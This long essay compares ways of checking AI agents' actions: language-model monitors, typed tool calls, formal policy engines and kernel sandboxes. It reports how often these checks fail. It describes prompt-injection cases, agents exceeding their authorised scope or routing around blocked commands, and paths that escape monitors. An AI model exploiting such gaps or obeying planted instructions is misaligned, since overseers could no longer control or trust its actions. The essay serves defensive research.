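The share of dangerous commands that the testers refused also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat.

The testers had none of their own work at stake, so developers on their own machines may be more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so they probably didn't raise the questions about consent that led to most of the monitor's misses in March. Neither point seems enough to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. But the study compares auto mode with people clicking through prompts, not with an expert checking each command. Anthropic describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually reviews every action.

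Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic had a model re-grade sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Developers chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

To test the monitor against deliberate attacks, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it the extra context about repositories. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but let through about 2% of those the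 earlier version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This suggests that the changes helped with more than the examples Apollo had shared, but neither percentage is an estimate of how often the monitor fails in ordinary use.

In another test that Anthropic commissioned, the firm Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models through planted instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09% succeeded on average. The agents resisted almost every attempt without the monitor, so the test could show little about how much the monitor helped. An outside researcher, Rehberger, has since reported a successful attack on Claude Code in auto mode, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, but the samples were too small to give a general success rate.

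### Requests that leave the limits unsaid

All of these favourable figures come from Anthropic, the monitor's maker. The first independent test, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), was much less favourable. It gave Claude Code 128 system-administration tasks with a clear goal but left the exact targets or the acceptable risk open. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the authorized scope. Part of the reason was that the monitor did not check file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all changes. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. But even among the actions it did check, the monitor missed 70.3% of those that went beyond the authorized scope and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap from Anthropic's 17% to a fundamentally different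 workload and do not treat the two results as contradictory.

Yang and colleagues help explain the high miss rates. In November 2026, they used the same tasks to test the model-based monitors in three coding agents. Claude Code's monitor approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93%, and the monitor in Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 80%. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke limits that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool result. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the monitor about this restriction. A careful person with the same information could easily have approved the deletion.

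They then added a statement of scope to each request and submitted the same actions again.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | Harmless actions blocked, original request | Harmless actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which can't be achieved just by making the monitor stricter. This is good evidence that a language model can compare an action with a limit when it is given the limit. Switching the monitor to a more capable model from the same company didn't make up for the missing information. Misses stayed about the same for Qwen Code and rose slightly for Codex.

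Yang and colleagues took the scope statements from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, but users will write worse ones. Monitors also made some errors even when the statement was perfect. In one run, Codex's monitor rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only medium in risk, and approved 16 of them, mostly citing their small scale or reversibility. In those cases, a low estimate of the harm outweighed the missing permission. Designers can fix this by setting a rule that a missing permission is enough to block an action.

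### Cost and delay

Language models are slower than pattern rules. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a general model that read the dialogue and the command took a median of 3.3 seconds per decision and cost about 1.7 cents per task. Sessions in the record of Zhu and colleagues averaged 101 tool calls, so checking every call at that speed would add over five minutes to an average session.

Products avoid most of this by checking fewer actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version for Codex, in which a separate agent reviews only actions that need to leave the sandbox. In the paper's illustration from internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. At that rate, a session of 101 calls would need about seven reviews. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 actions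 and denied 7. After the denials, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The low denial rate doesn't measure the reviewer's accuracy, but the reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions.

Smaller models can also reduce the delay. The fastest model that Beno tested, Jev 1.14, took a median of 120 milliseconds to check one tool call against 27 rules, at 46 cents per thousand calls. Its accuracy depended on how the rules were written. With a one-sentence definition for each rule, it detected 89.3% of hazards but interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. Adding examples and counterexamples raised detection to 98.2% and cut interruptions to 4.8%. These results may not carry over fully to real sessions, because the data were synthetic and Beno works for a company that is building a product on such models.

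Since August, Anthropic has not charged for the monitor's tokens on its individual and Team plans, but the checks still count toward usage on Enterprise and API accounts. Most developers would probably find a delay of a few seconds on a minority of actions less of a burden than answering the prompts themselves.

### One model judging another

Trębacz and colleagues argue that having one language model watch another is less circular than it may seem, because the two have different jobs. Training optimizes the main agent to complete the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only decides whether an action should run. This separation addresses the pressure to finish, but two models from the same company may still share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues describe the design as one that "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", and acknowledge that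 red-teaming misled their reviewer into approving some commands. They also acknowledge that an agent strategically hiding its intent could write a request that looks harmless.

Using a language model as the monitor means losing determinism. Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's monitor three times, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. An auditor can therefore learn only the probability that the monitor would block a particular command.

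A model can also look like a better monitor than it is if only its misses are counted. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's usual monitor with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1 of the 24. But the new model had refused to answer any of the second-stage requests, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. False blocks on 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134.

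For some narrow questions, a simple classifier can do better than a language model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether monitors could detect agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no language-model judge exceeded 0.65 on customer-service tasks. A classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 and ran 3,300 times faster. But it had been trained on labelled examples from similar tasks, which a monitor for arbitrary commands doesn't usually have.

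In auto mode, Claude Code still applies its deny rules, and does so before the monitor runs. A user can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the monitor normally enforces it by rereading the transcript at each check. But in a long session, Claude Code compresses the conversation to save space, and the message that stated the limit can disappear. Anthropic advises users to write a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

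## The case for requiring typed actions

A deny rule works only if the monitor recognises the forbidden action, and both pattern rules and language models have to recognise it from text. Supporters of typed actions want to remove that task by having the harness parse the agent's output once into an object with a named operation and named fields. The monitor judges this object before the harness runs it. No other program interprets the text, so none can read it differently.

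In the hotel example, the harness turns the model's output into a record with the operation `cancel_booking` and the integer 4127. The monitor compares 4127 with the guest's bookings, and the harness passes the same record to the function that cancels bookings.

### Testing the argument

If the harness parses the output wrongly, for example by dropping a field, the agent will do something other than what the model wrote, which makes the agent less reliable. But the monitor checks the same parsed action that the harness runs, so a parsing error alone can't get an unchecked action past the monitor.

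For typed actions to work, the monitor and the tool must share the parsed object, not just the text it came from. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, describes an Android flaw that shows why. One component checked the signature on an app package and another installed the package, but they interpreted the file differently, so a phone could install unverified contents. The eventual fix included using one parser for both jobs.

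The tool must also keep the fields separate when it acts. If `cancel_booking` pastes its arguments into a database query or a shell command, another program has to parse the combined text and may interpret it differently from the monitor. An integer is fairly safe here because it contains only digits and perhaps a minus sign, but many tools also accept free text, such as a guest's name, which isn't safe.

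Finally, the relevant facts must stay the same between the check and the execution. A harness can easily keep the object unchanged, but it can't stop the hotel's records from changing. Suppose a colleague transfers booking 4127 to another guest just after the monitor confirms who owns it. The harness then runs exactly the call the monitor approved and cancels a stranger's room. Monitors that read text have the same problem, and typed actions don't solve it. The system needs a separate way to ensure the facts behind an approval still hold when the action takes effect.

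### Two precedents in computer security

The argument is older than AI agents. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, treats the inputs a program accepts as a language with a grammar. One of its slogans, "Full Recognition Before Processing!", means that a program should check its whole input against the grammar before acting on any of it. The grammar should also be as simple as the job allows.

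Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, explain why simplicity matters when two programs have to interpret the same message. An algorithm can decide whether two grammars accept the same strings if both are deterministic context-free or simpler. No general algorithm exists for more complex grammars, so testing cannot establish that two parsers always agree. They apply this to intrusion detection systems, which watch a vulnerable program's input and try to predict what the program will do with it. Such a system has to interpret the input the same way the program does, and they conclude that adding one is not a viable way to secure the program.

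That conclusion seems too strong for command monitors, since the strict subset of shell that Codex accepts already follows the LangSec advice to keep the grammar simple. But the argument explains why a monitor for the full shell language keeps needing corrections.

Momot and colleagues tried to measure how much this kind of discipline would help by examining 47 vulnerabilities reported between January 2015 and June 2016 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They estimated that 35 would not have occurred if the library's design had avoided seven input-handling faults, such as mixing validation with processing. They made these judgements themselves and in hindsight, so the estimate may be generous. Even half that number would be a large share, since one would expect cryptography to be the library's main difficulty.

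Momot and colleagues name JSON as a format that can stay within the recommended limit, but a simple grammar isn't always enough. Sassaman and colleagues give the example of web requests in which the same key appears twice. The standard doesn't specify which value counts, so programs interpret these requests differently. This is a reason to pass on the parsed object even when the format is simple.

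The other precedent comes from databases. Many programs build a query by joining fixed text in SQL, a database language, to whatever a user typed. The database receives one string and must separate the commands from the data. In an SQL injection attack, the attacker types text that changes the structure of the query. Developers often try to prevent this by "sanitising" the text, which means removing or marking characters that have a special meaning in SQL.

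A parameterised query avoids the problem by sending the command and the data separately. The developer writes `DELETE FROM bookings WHERE id = ?`, and the database parses it with the question mark as an empty slot. The value fills the slot afterwards and cannot change the command's structure, which the database has already fixed. CISA and FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) recommends this method to software makers and calls sanitising "brittle, difficult to enforce at scale".

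An alternative is to keep the string but check it with the database's own grammar. Dejector, a 2005 system that Sassaman and colleagues describe, did this for PostgreSQL. It cut PostgreSQL's grammar down to the rules needed for a set of known good queries and rejected any query those rules didn't allow. Several similar checkers used a different SQL grammar from the database they protected, and none of their developers proved that the two were equivalent. Dejector avoided that problem, but it was tied to one exact version of PostgreSQL's parser.

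Parameterised queries are only a partial analogy for typed agent actions, because in a query a trusted developer chooses the command and only the value comes from outside. An agent also chooses the operation, and text planted by an outsider may have influenced that choice. Typed actions stop a booking number from turning into a second command, but they don't stop the agent from choosing `cancel_booking` when it shouldn't.

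The history of SQL injection also shows that a good interface helps only if people have to use it. The MySQL database introduced prepared statements, which allow parameterised queries, in 2004. SQL injection remained on a list of the most dangerous software weaknesses in 2023 because developers could still build queries as strings. Similarly, an agent can bypass typed tools if its harness also offers a general shell tool.

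### How constrained decoding produces a valid call

A harness can check a finished call against the schema and return an error if it doesn't fit. The serving software can instead use constrained decoding, which prevents the model from finishing a call that breaks the schema. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) describes this method, which is applied at every token.

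1. Track the grammar state, which records how far the output has got through the required structure.
2. List the tokens that could come next without breaking the grammar.
3. Set the probability of every other token to zero.
4. Rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and sample the next token from them.

If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and m(t) is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, the new probability is

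p′(t) = m(t) p(t) / Σ m(u) p(u),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

Suppose the hotel uses this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "operation": {"enum": ["view_booking", "cancel_booking"]},
    "booking_id": {"type": "integer"}
  },
  "required": ["operation", "booking_id"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The table shows four points in the generation of one call, with invented probabilities. In this example, the software also fixes the field order and the spacing, so the model has no choice about the text between these points.

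| End of the output so far | Model's probabilities | After masking and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| `"operation": "` | `refund` 0.40, `cancel` 0.30, `the` 0.20, `view` 0.10 | `cancel` 0.75, `view` 0.25 |
| `"operation": "cancel` | `_booking` 0.90, `_room` 0.10 | `_booking` 1.00 |
| `"booking_id":` | `41` 0.48, `"` 0.30, `38` 0.12, `null` 0.10 | `41` 0.80, `38` 0.20 |
| `"booking_id": 41` | `27` 0.90, `}` 0.06, `or` 0.04 | `27` 0.94, `}` 0.06 |

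In the third row, the software excludes the quotation mark because it would start a string where the schema requires an integer. In the last row, both remaining tokens are valid. The token `27` would extend the number to 4127, and the closing brace would end the call as a request to cancel booking 41.

The first row shows a risk of the method. The model's most likely choice was a refund, which isn't on the list. Masking transferred that probability to the listed operations, making a valid cancellation the most likely result. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) explains that a list of tool names determines which answers the model can give, not just how it writes them. If the agent should be able to do nothing, the list needs an entry for that.

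Checking the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, since it often has tens of thousands of tokens. Willard and Louf compute in advance which tokens each grammar state permits, so looking them up takes roughly constant time. For nested formats such as JSON, the software must also track which brackets are still open.

Agents complicate constrained decoding because they alternate between ordinary text and tool calls, and each tool has its own fields. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) handles this by letting the model write freely until it produces the tag that opens a call to a particular tool, then applying that tool's schema until the call ends. In tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, this took at most 6% longer than generating without constraints, so speed is no longer a strong objection to constrained decoding.

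### What a schema leaves open

A well-formed call can still be a bad decision, which is the most common objection to typed actions. A schema only specifies what the action is, so a policy is still needed to determine whether to allow it. The next table separates these two questions for the hotel's schema.

| The schema guarantees that | It doesn't guarantee that |
|---|---|
| the operation is `view_booking` or `cancel_booking` | the guest asked for that operation |
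| the call has a `booking_id` and no undeclared fields | the agent took the number from a reliable source |
| the `booking_id` is an integer | the booking exists and belongs to this guest |

A schema can enforce a small part of the policy. If the harness builds a new schema for each conversation, it can list the guest's own booking numbers as the only permitted values, or leave out `cancel_booking`. But the list can become outdated after the harness builds it, and the schema can't express a condition such as "only after the guest has confirmed".

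Checking calls one at a time also can't reveal a call that the agent should have made but didn't. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 office and customer-service scenarios. Among the stronger models, missing calls, such as not checking for conflicts before creating a calendar event, accounted for 52% to 57% of failures. Naik and colleagues added three checks before execution, for arguments that didn't match the schema, skipped tools, and irrelevant calls. Together, the checks recovered 19.9% of failures, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

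### Rules over fields

Typed fields make a policy much easier to write, because each condition can refer to a value by name. The hotel might use this rule:

```text
allow cancel_booking
  if booking_id belongs to the current guest
  and the booking's arrival date is after today
```

Both conditions depend on facts that aren't in the call, not on how the agent phrased its output, so the monitor has to look up the owner and the arrival date in the hotel's records.

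*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. The response can be to ask the user, have the model review its own action, run a different action, or stop. In the paper's example, an agent is about to transfer money, the check finds that the recipient isn't a family member, and the agent must ask the user before continuing.

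AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions in tests with simulated household robots. The robots' actions were already typed, with operations such as `pick` and `open`. For code, the trigger is only that the agent is about to run Python, and one of the checks tests whether a command is destructive, so the monitor is judging text again. The tests also differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the gap between the results to typing alone.

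Fixed rules don't suit an agent whose tasks keep changing. A rule that allows email is right when the user asks the agent to write to Alice, but too broad when the task is only to summarise messages. In Shi, He and colleagues' *Progent* (2025), a language model writes a policy for each task, made up of rules over tool names and arguments. Ordinary software enforces the policy by blocking any call that matches none of the rules.

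In one Progent example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a chat service, so the model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has learned the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The policy has no rule allowing `send_email`, so Progent blocks the call.

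The planted text could also persuade the model to propose such a rule. To guard against this, Progent checks every proposed change with a solver, a program that can prove whether the new policy allows any call that the old one didn't. Progent applies a narrower policy automatically, but a broader one needs approval. On the AgentDojo tests, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

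The solver can prove that a policy has become broader, but not that the change is justified. In the example, the legitimate request for Slack and the malicious request for email both come from messages the agent read, and whoever approves the changes has to tell them apart. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text may lead Progent to relax its constraints, and that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. The first warning applies mainly if the developer has set Progent to approve expansions automatically, or if a person approves them without reading them, while the second applies to every system of this kind.

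CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) also addresses the source of the data. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as keeping the trusted plan separate from untrusted data and using capabilities, a form of permission, to restrict where information can flow. This covers a gap in rules over fields, which can check that a recipient is on an approved list but can't tell, from the fields alone, whether the body of the message contains text from a private file.

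### LeanGuard

The rules in Sankar and colleagues' own system can refer to past events as well as fields, and a mathematical proof shows that the software enforces the rules as written. They wrote the system in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check proofs.

The agent makes an ordinary tool call, which LeanGuard intercepts before it reaches the tool and treats as an untrusted proposal. LeanGuard ignores any claim in the agent's output that the customer has agreed.

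LeanGuard then collects evidence from trusted sources. A program called an adapter checks the arguments, takes a snapshot of the relevant database records and derives the facts needed to apply the policy, such as who owns an order. LeanGuard also keeps its own journal of earlier actions. Text inside a tool's output never counts as evidence, so a planted note saying the customer has approved a refund has no effect on the decision.

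The policy has three kinds of rules. A permit puts an action into an authorised class, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid blocks an action. LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permit holds, every applicable requirement holds, no applicable forbid holds, and it evaluated all relevant rules without an error. For the hotel, a permit might cover `cancel_booking`, with requirements that the guest owns the booking, the agent looked it up earlier in the conversation, and the guest confirmed the cancellation.

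The condition about errors prevents a call from being allowed because data is missing. Suppose a rule allows a cancellation if the guest has not checked in, but the check-in record is missing. A carelessly written program might treat "checked in" as false and allow the cancellation. LeanGuard treats the missing record as an error and denies the call.

Rules about the past use three operators. "Previous" means that something was true at the last relevant event, "once" means that it happened at some earlier point, and "since" means that a condition has stayed true from some event onwards. A policy author can limit each operator to one customer or booking, so that looking up booking 4130 doesn't satisfy a requirement to look up booking 4127 first.

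Sankar and colleagues proved that the program that evaluates the rules agrees, for every possible history, with a separate definition of the policy language. That definition is written in temporal logic, a formal system for statements about sequences of events. So if LeanGuard allows a call, the call satisfies the formal policy. Lean checks the proofs once, when a developer builds the policy, so they cause no delay at run time.

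This guarantee assumes that the evidence reflects the real state of the system and that every call that matters goes through LeanGuard. The first assumption would fail if a colleague transferred the hotel booking just after the snapshot. LeanGuard reduces this danger by giving each snapshot a fingerprint of the state that the decision relies on. A customer's confirmation applies only to one exact action, set of arguments and fingerprint, and the agent can use it only once. LeanGuard also records an approved call before the tool runs, so an agent that gets no reply can't simply repeat a refund. The proof covers the decision, but not all the changes other people may make to the database afterwards.

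### What LeanGuard achieved

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The τ²-bench tests contain 278 customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms, with a language model playing the customer. The DTap tests contain harmless tasks and prompt-injection attacks, which are either direct or planted in material the agent reads. "Feedback" means the agent learned which rule it had broken and received a hint.

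| | No monitor | LeanGuard, no feedback | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: forbidden calls that changed data | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | not tested | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | not tested | 3.8% |
| DTap: harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | not tested | 12.5% |

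The zeros in the first row follow from the design, because LeanGuard's own policy defines which calls are forbidden. The row still shows that agents without a monitor do make such calls and that none got through in practice. The 33 is a minimum because replaying the recordings can't establish whether a customer had consented.

On τ²-bench, agents completed fewer tasks with feedback, but the overall drop was small enough to be due to chance. Retail success fell by 7.9 percentage points, partly offset by gains in the other two areas. When Sankar and colleagues repeated the test with one model and four runs per task, retail success fell by 11.9 points. One retail rule was stricter than the benchmark's own policy, which may explain some of the loss.

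The DTap result is weaker than it looks because the agents had permission to read data but not to change it, so LeanGuard blocked attacks and legitimate bookings alike. Telecoms gives a fairer comparison because its harmless tasks rarely required changes. With LeanGuard, success stayed at about 75% on those tasks and fell from 55.1% to 2.4% for direct attacks. LeanGuard also denied 2,728 general shell commands because it couldn't determine what they would do. Refusing such commands can keep a typed monitor reliable, but it also blocks work that an agent may need to do.

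Rules that check only a call's name and arguments were much less effective on τ²-bench. Sankar and colleagues ran Progent on the same tasks and found that a forbidden call took effect in 2.0% of episodes with no monitor and 2.6% with Progent, a difference that could easily be chance. Many of the violations involved doing things in the wrong order, such as changing a phone line before identifying the customer. This shows that some policies need a record of what happened earlier, though it isn't a fair test of Progent's main purpose, which is to stop planted instructions.

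Typed fields also make it easier to correct a denied call. With feedback, agents later completed 9.1% of the actions that LeanGuard had denied, compared with 5.5% without it. Sankar and colleagues also had Lean search for a small change to the arguments that would make the call comply with the policy. For example, if an account has spent 60 of its 100 units and the agent asks for 70 more, Lean can propose 40. The search found a provably permitted change for 88 of 252 denials caused by argument values, usually within 2 milliseconds. Sankar and colleagues ran the search only on recordings, so agents never received the proposals. A permitted change may not be what the customer wants, and a person still has to define which changes preserve the customer's intent.

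### Who writes the policy

Moving the decision from text to a formal policy requires somebody to write the policy correctly. For τ²-bench, a language model drafted rules from the benchmark's written policies, and people reviewed and corrected them. The final set has 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines. The proof can't detect a requirement that the reviewers left out or misunderstood, and the rules cover only the parts of the written policies that a monitor can enforce on tool calls.

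A language model acting as judge still flagged 88 episodes as policy violations, even though LeanGuard, with feedback, had allowed every call in them. Some flags were mistakes by the judge, which had ignored evidence that LeanGuard had checked. Others involved requirements that the formal policy didn't include. In others, the model simulating the customer's confirmation screen had recorded consent incorrectly, so the evidence was wrong.

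An agent can do harm without taking a forbidden action. In all 289 DTap attacks that succeeded despite LeanGuard, LeanGuard had allowed either no tool calls or only calls that read data. The agent did the damage in its reply, for example by misstating a bill or inventing a company policy. A monitor for tool calls doesn't check replies, however precise its schemas are.

The guest who wanted only a later arrival is a harder case, because the harm does come from a tool call. The call to cancel booking 4127 is valid, the guest owns the booking, and the agent has looked it up, so a policy that checks only those conditions would allow the cancellation. Requiring confirmation would help if the screen names the action plainly and the guest reads it before agreeing.

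## The case for checking effects instead of text

LeanGuard refused general shell commands because it couldn't determine in advance what they would do. A monitor that checks effects doesn't have to predict them from the command's text. An agent can delete a file with a shell command, a line of Python or a script it wrote an hour earlier, but each time a running process has to request the deletion from the kernel, the core of the operating system. Processes also use these requests, known as system calls, to write files, open connections and start other programs. A limit on system calls therefore applies however the agent phrased the action.

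NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* bases this case on its security testers' experience. A check in the harness can inspect a tool call and its arguments, but once the call starts another program, the harness cannot observe or control what that program does. Operating-system limits cover every process in the sandbox, including those started by other programs. NVIDIA concludes that these limits should make rules about commands redundant, except as a backup in case the sandbox is misconfigured.

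### Authority instead of wording

Li and Zhao have a more theoretical reason to distrust text. When a model writes something defamatory, the harm is in the output, so a classifier can learn to recognise it from labelled examples. The safety of an action depends on two other things: the authority it uses, auth(a), and the authority the user granted, A. The action is within bounds if

auth(a) ⊆ A.

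The call `delete_user(7731)` looks the same whether an administrator asked for the deletion or an outsider planted the request in a document. Li and Zhao cite a test in which a model trained to reject planted instructions carried out deletions like this one in 78% of attacks, although the version without that training refused. The training had taught the model to recognize the usual wording of attacks, which these requests lacked.

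Agents also exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them. In another study that Li and Zhao cite, agents used only the minimum authority a task required in under 15% of requests. One reason is that narrow tools require more arguments, such as a particular folder or account, so broad tools are easier to call.

Li and Zhao therefore want to replace refusal, which blocks a whole action, with least privilege, which lets the agent do the task using only the authority granted. Before each action, a mechanism outside the model would compare auth(a) with the granted authority, A. This is a good argument for giving the monitor the grant as an input, but it doesn't show that the monitor belongs in the kernel, and Li and Zhao put the check at the tool call. A language model can use the grant too, as Yang and colleagues found when they stated the scope in each request. Somebody still has to write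 A down, which Li and Zhao list as an open problem for open-ended tasks.

### What a sandbox enforces

A sandbox's settings define part of what an agent is permitted to do, in terms of folders and network addresses. According to Anthropic, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can by default write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Its network connections must go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each host name against a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty. The same limits apply to every process the command starts. Anthropic says that the boundary holds "regardless of what the model chose to run", even if a command does more than its name suggests.

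The approval prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the sandbox limits what the script can do without anyone having to read it. The script can still ruin the project's own files, but the operating system blocks it from changing the user's shell startup file, and it can't contact a new host until somebody approves the connection. The sandbox restricts reading files less than changing them, so the script can read most files on the computer, including those that contain passwords and keys, unless the user has denied access to them.

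OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the same inheritance in Codex, where package managers and test runners have the same limits as the command that started them. Codex turns its sandbox on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex also keeps the network off and makes the project's git folder read-only.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in file tools follow permission rules instead, and hooks and local tool servers run with the user's full access. A user who wants one boundary around everything has to run Claude Code itself inside a container or virtual machine.

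### Following an action through other programs

Folder and network limits can't express a rule such as "run the tests before committing". In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that enforces such rules in the Linux kernel. It attaches labels to processes and files, and passes the labels on when one process starts another or reads a file. They tested it on 38 rules from real projects, with five recordings of agent work for each rule. In two recordings the agent followed the rule, and in the other three it broke the rule directly, through a script, or behind a harmless-looking starting point.

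| Monitor | Violations put right, of 114 | Compliant recordings wrongly stopped, of 76 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns applied to tool calls | 38 | 28 | 45.3% |
| Language model reading tool calls | 44 | 28 | 48.4% |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 24 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 | 75.8% |

A violation counted as corrected only if the monitor reacted and the agent then complied. On detection alone, ActPlane caught 77.2% of violations and the three tool-call monitors caught between 34% and 40%. All four did about equally well on direct violations, but the tool-call monitors caught almost none of the indirect ones. Zheng and colleagues designed the test to include indirect violations, so the gap would be smaller for an agent that mostly acts directly. The results still show that a tool-call monitor loses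 track of an action once another program carries it out.

Without explanations, ActPlane still detected 75.4% of violations, but the agent complied after only 31.4% of those detections. With explanations, the agent complied after 97.7% of detections. Ordinary sandboxes often return a bare error such as "operation not permitted", so an agent may not learn which rule it broke or how to comply.

A rule in the kernel can also depend on names. An ActPlane rule about running `git` doesn't cover a different program that does the same job, although the kernel still handles that program's file writes and connections. To cover both, whoever writes the rule has to describe the effect instead of naming the program, which isn't always possible. Zheng and colleagues found 1,361 rules in the instruction files of 64 popular projects and judged that kernel events could enforce 607 of them (45%). The rest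 concerned what files should contain or how the agent should reason and communicate.

### Which actions reach a monitor

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) examines which actions a monitor gets to check, not whether its verdicts are right. It lists 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect, and eight designs. One design has no monitor, and the others differ in where the monitor sits and what traffic passes through it.

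| Position of the monitor | Paths it always checks, of 15 | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | Full content of the call |
| Gateway for remote and local tool servers, with other network traffic blocked | 3 | Full content of the call |
| The harness's own permission check | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

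A gateway is a program that relays calls between the harness and its tool servers. In the hotel example, it would receive `cancel_booking` and the number 4127. A kernel monitor would receive a request to send data to the booking server's address, mixed with events from unrelated programs. Moving the monitor towards the kernel therefore lets it cover more paths but removes most of the information it needs to judge each action.

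Every design above the kernel misses the same five paths, so combining those designs doesn't help. The paths are file or network operations by the harness process itself, requests to a helper program on the same machine, jobs handed to a scheduler, processes that outlive the call that started them, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. The first category seems too broad. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's file tools as an example, but Anthropic says permission rules apply to those tools. Those rules check the request but not the file operation that follows.

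An agent can also act without a tool call if the harness parses the model's reply and acts on it, as the coding agent Aider does. A monitor that checks only tool calls misses these actions, even if every tool has a strict schema. A gateway can stop such an action only if the action opens a network connection that the gateway blocks. The kernel still receives the file write or connection.

To test their analysis, Toyoda and colleagues replayed 15 fixed actions without a language model, so every run was identical. They compared each monitor's records with those of a separate sensor in the kernel, and classified each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. The actions covered only four of the 15 paths. They derived the results for the other 11 from the designs. Those 11 include four of the five paths that escape everything above the kernel.

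Together, a gateway and the harness's permission check checked all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. ActPlane, the kernel monitor, checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. The thirteen paths are therefore those a kernel monitor could cover, while a real product covers only the events its developers chose to intercept. The two setups together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, which supports using both more than it supports replacing one with the other.

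### A permitted email and a forbidden one

Suppose the hotel's agent emails an invoice to the guest and then sends the same invoice to a stranger. Both messages go to the same mail server over an encrypted connection, so a network rule that allows one allows the other. *AgentKernel* (2026) makes the same point about files, where a write that follows from sound reasoning and one that follows from a planted memory are identical as system calls. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tests security, which may be allowed to attack a simulated target but not a real service, even if it can reach that service.

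*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains why ordinary software has less of this problem. An operating system controls which folders a browser can write to, and the browser, which has more context, controls which cookies go to which website. But agents turn a general instruction directly into low-level actions, with no layer in between that could make the finer decision.

Tracking where data came from can prevent some leaks without anyone reading the messages an agent sends. In ActPlane, a process that reads a password file gets a label, and a rule can stop any process with that label from connecting to an outside address. This would also block a legitimate program that needs a password to log in to an outside service, unless the rule makes an exception for that service's address.

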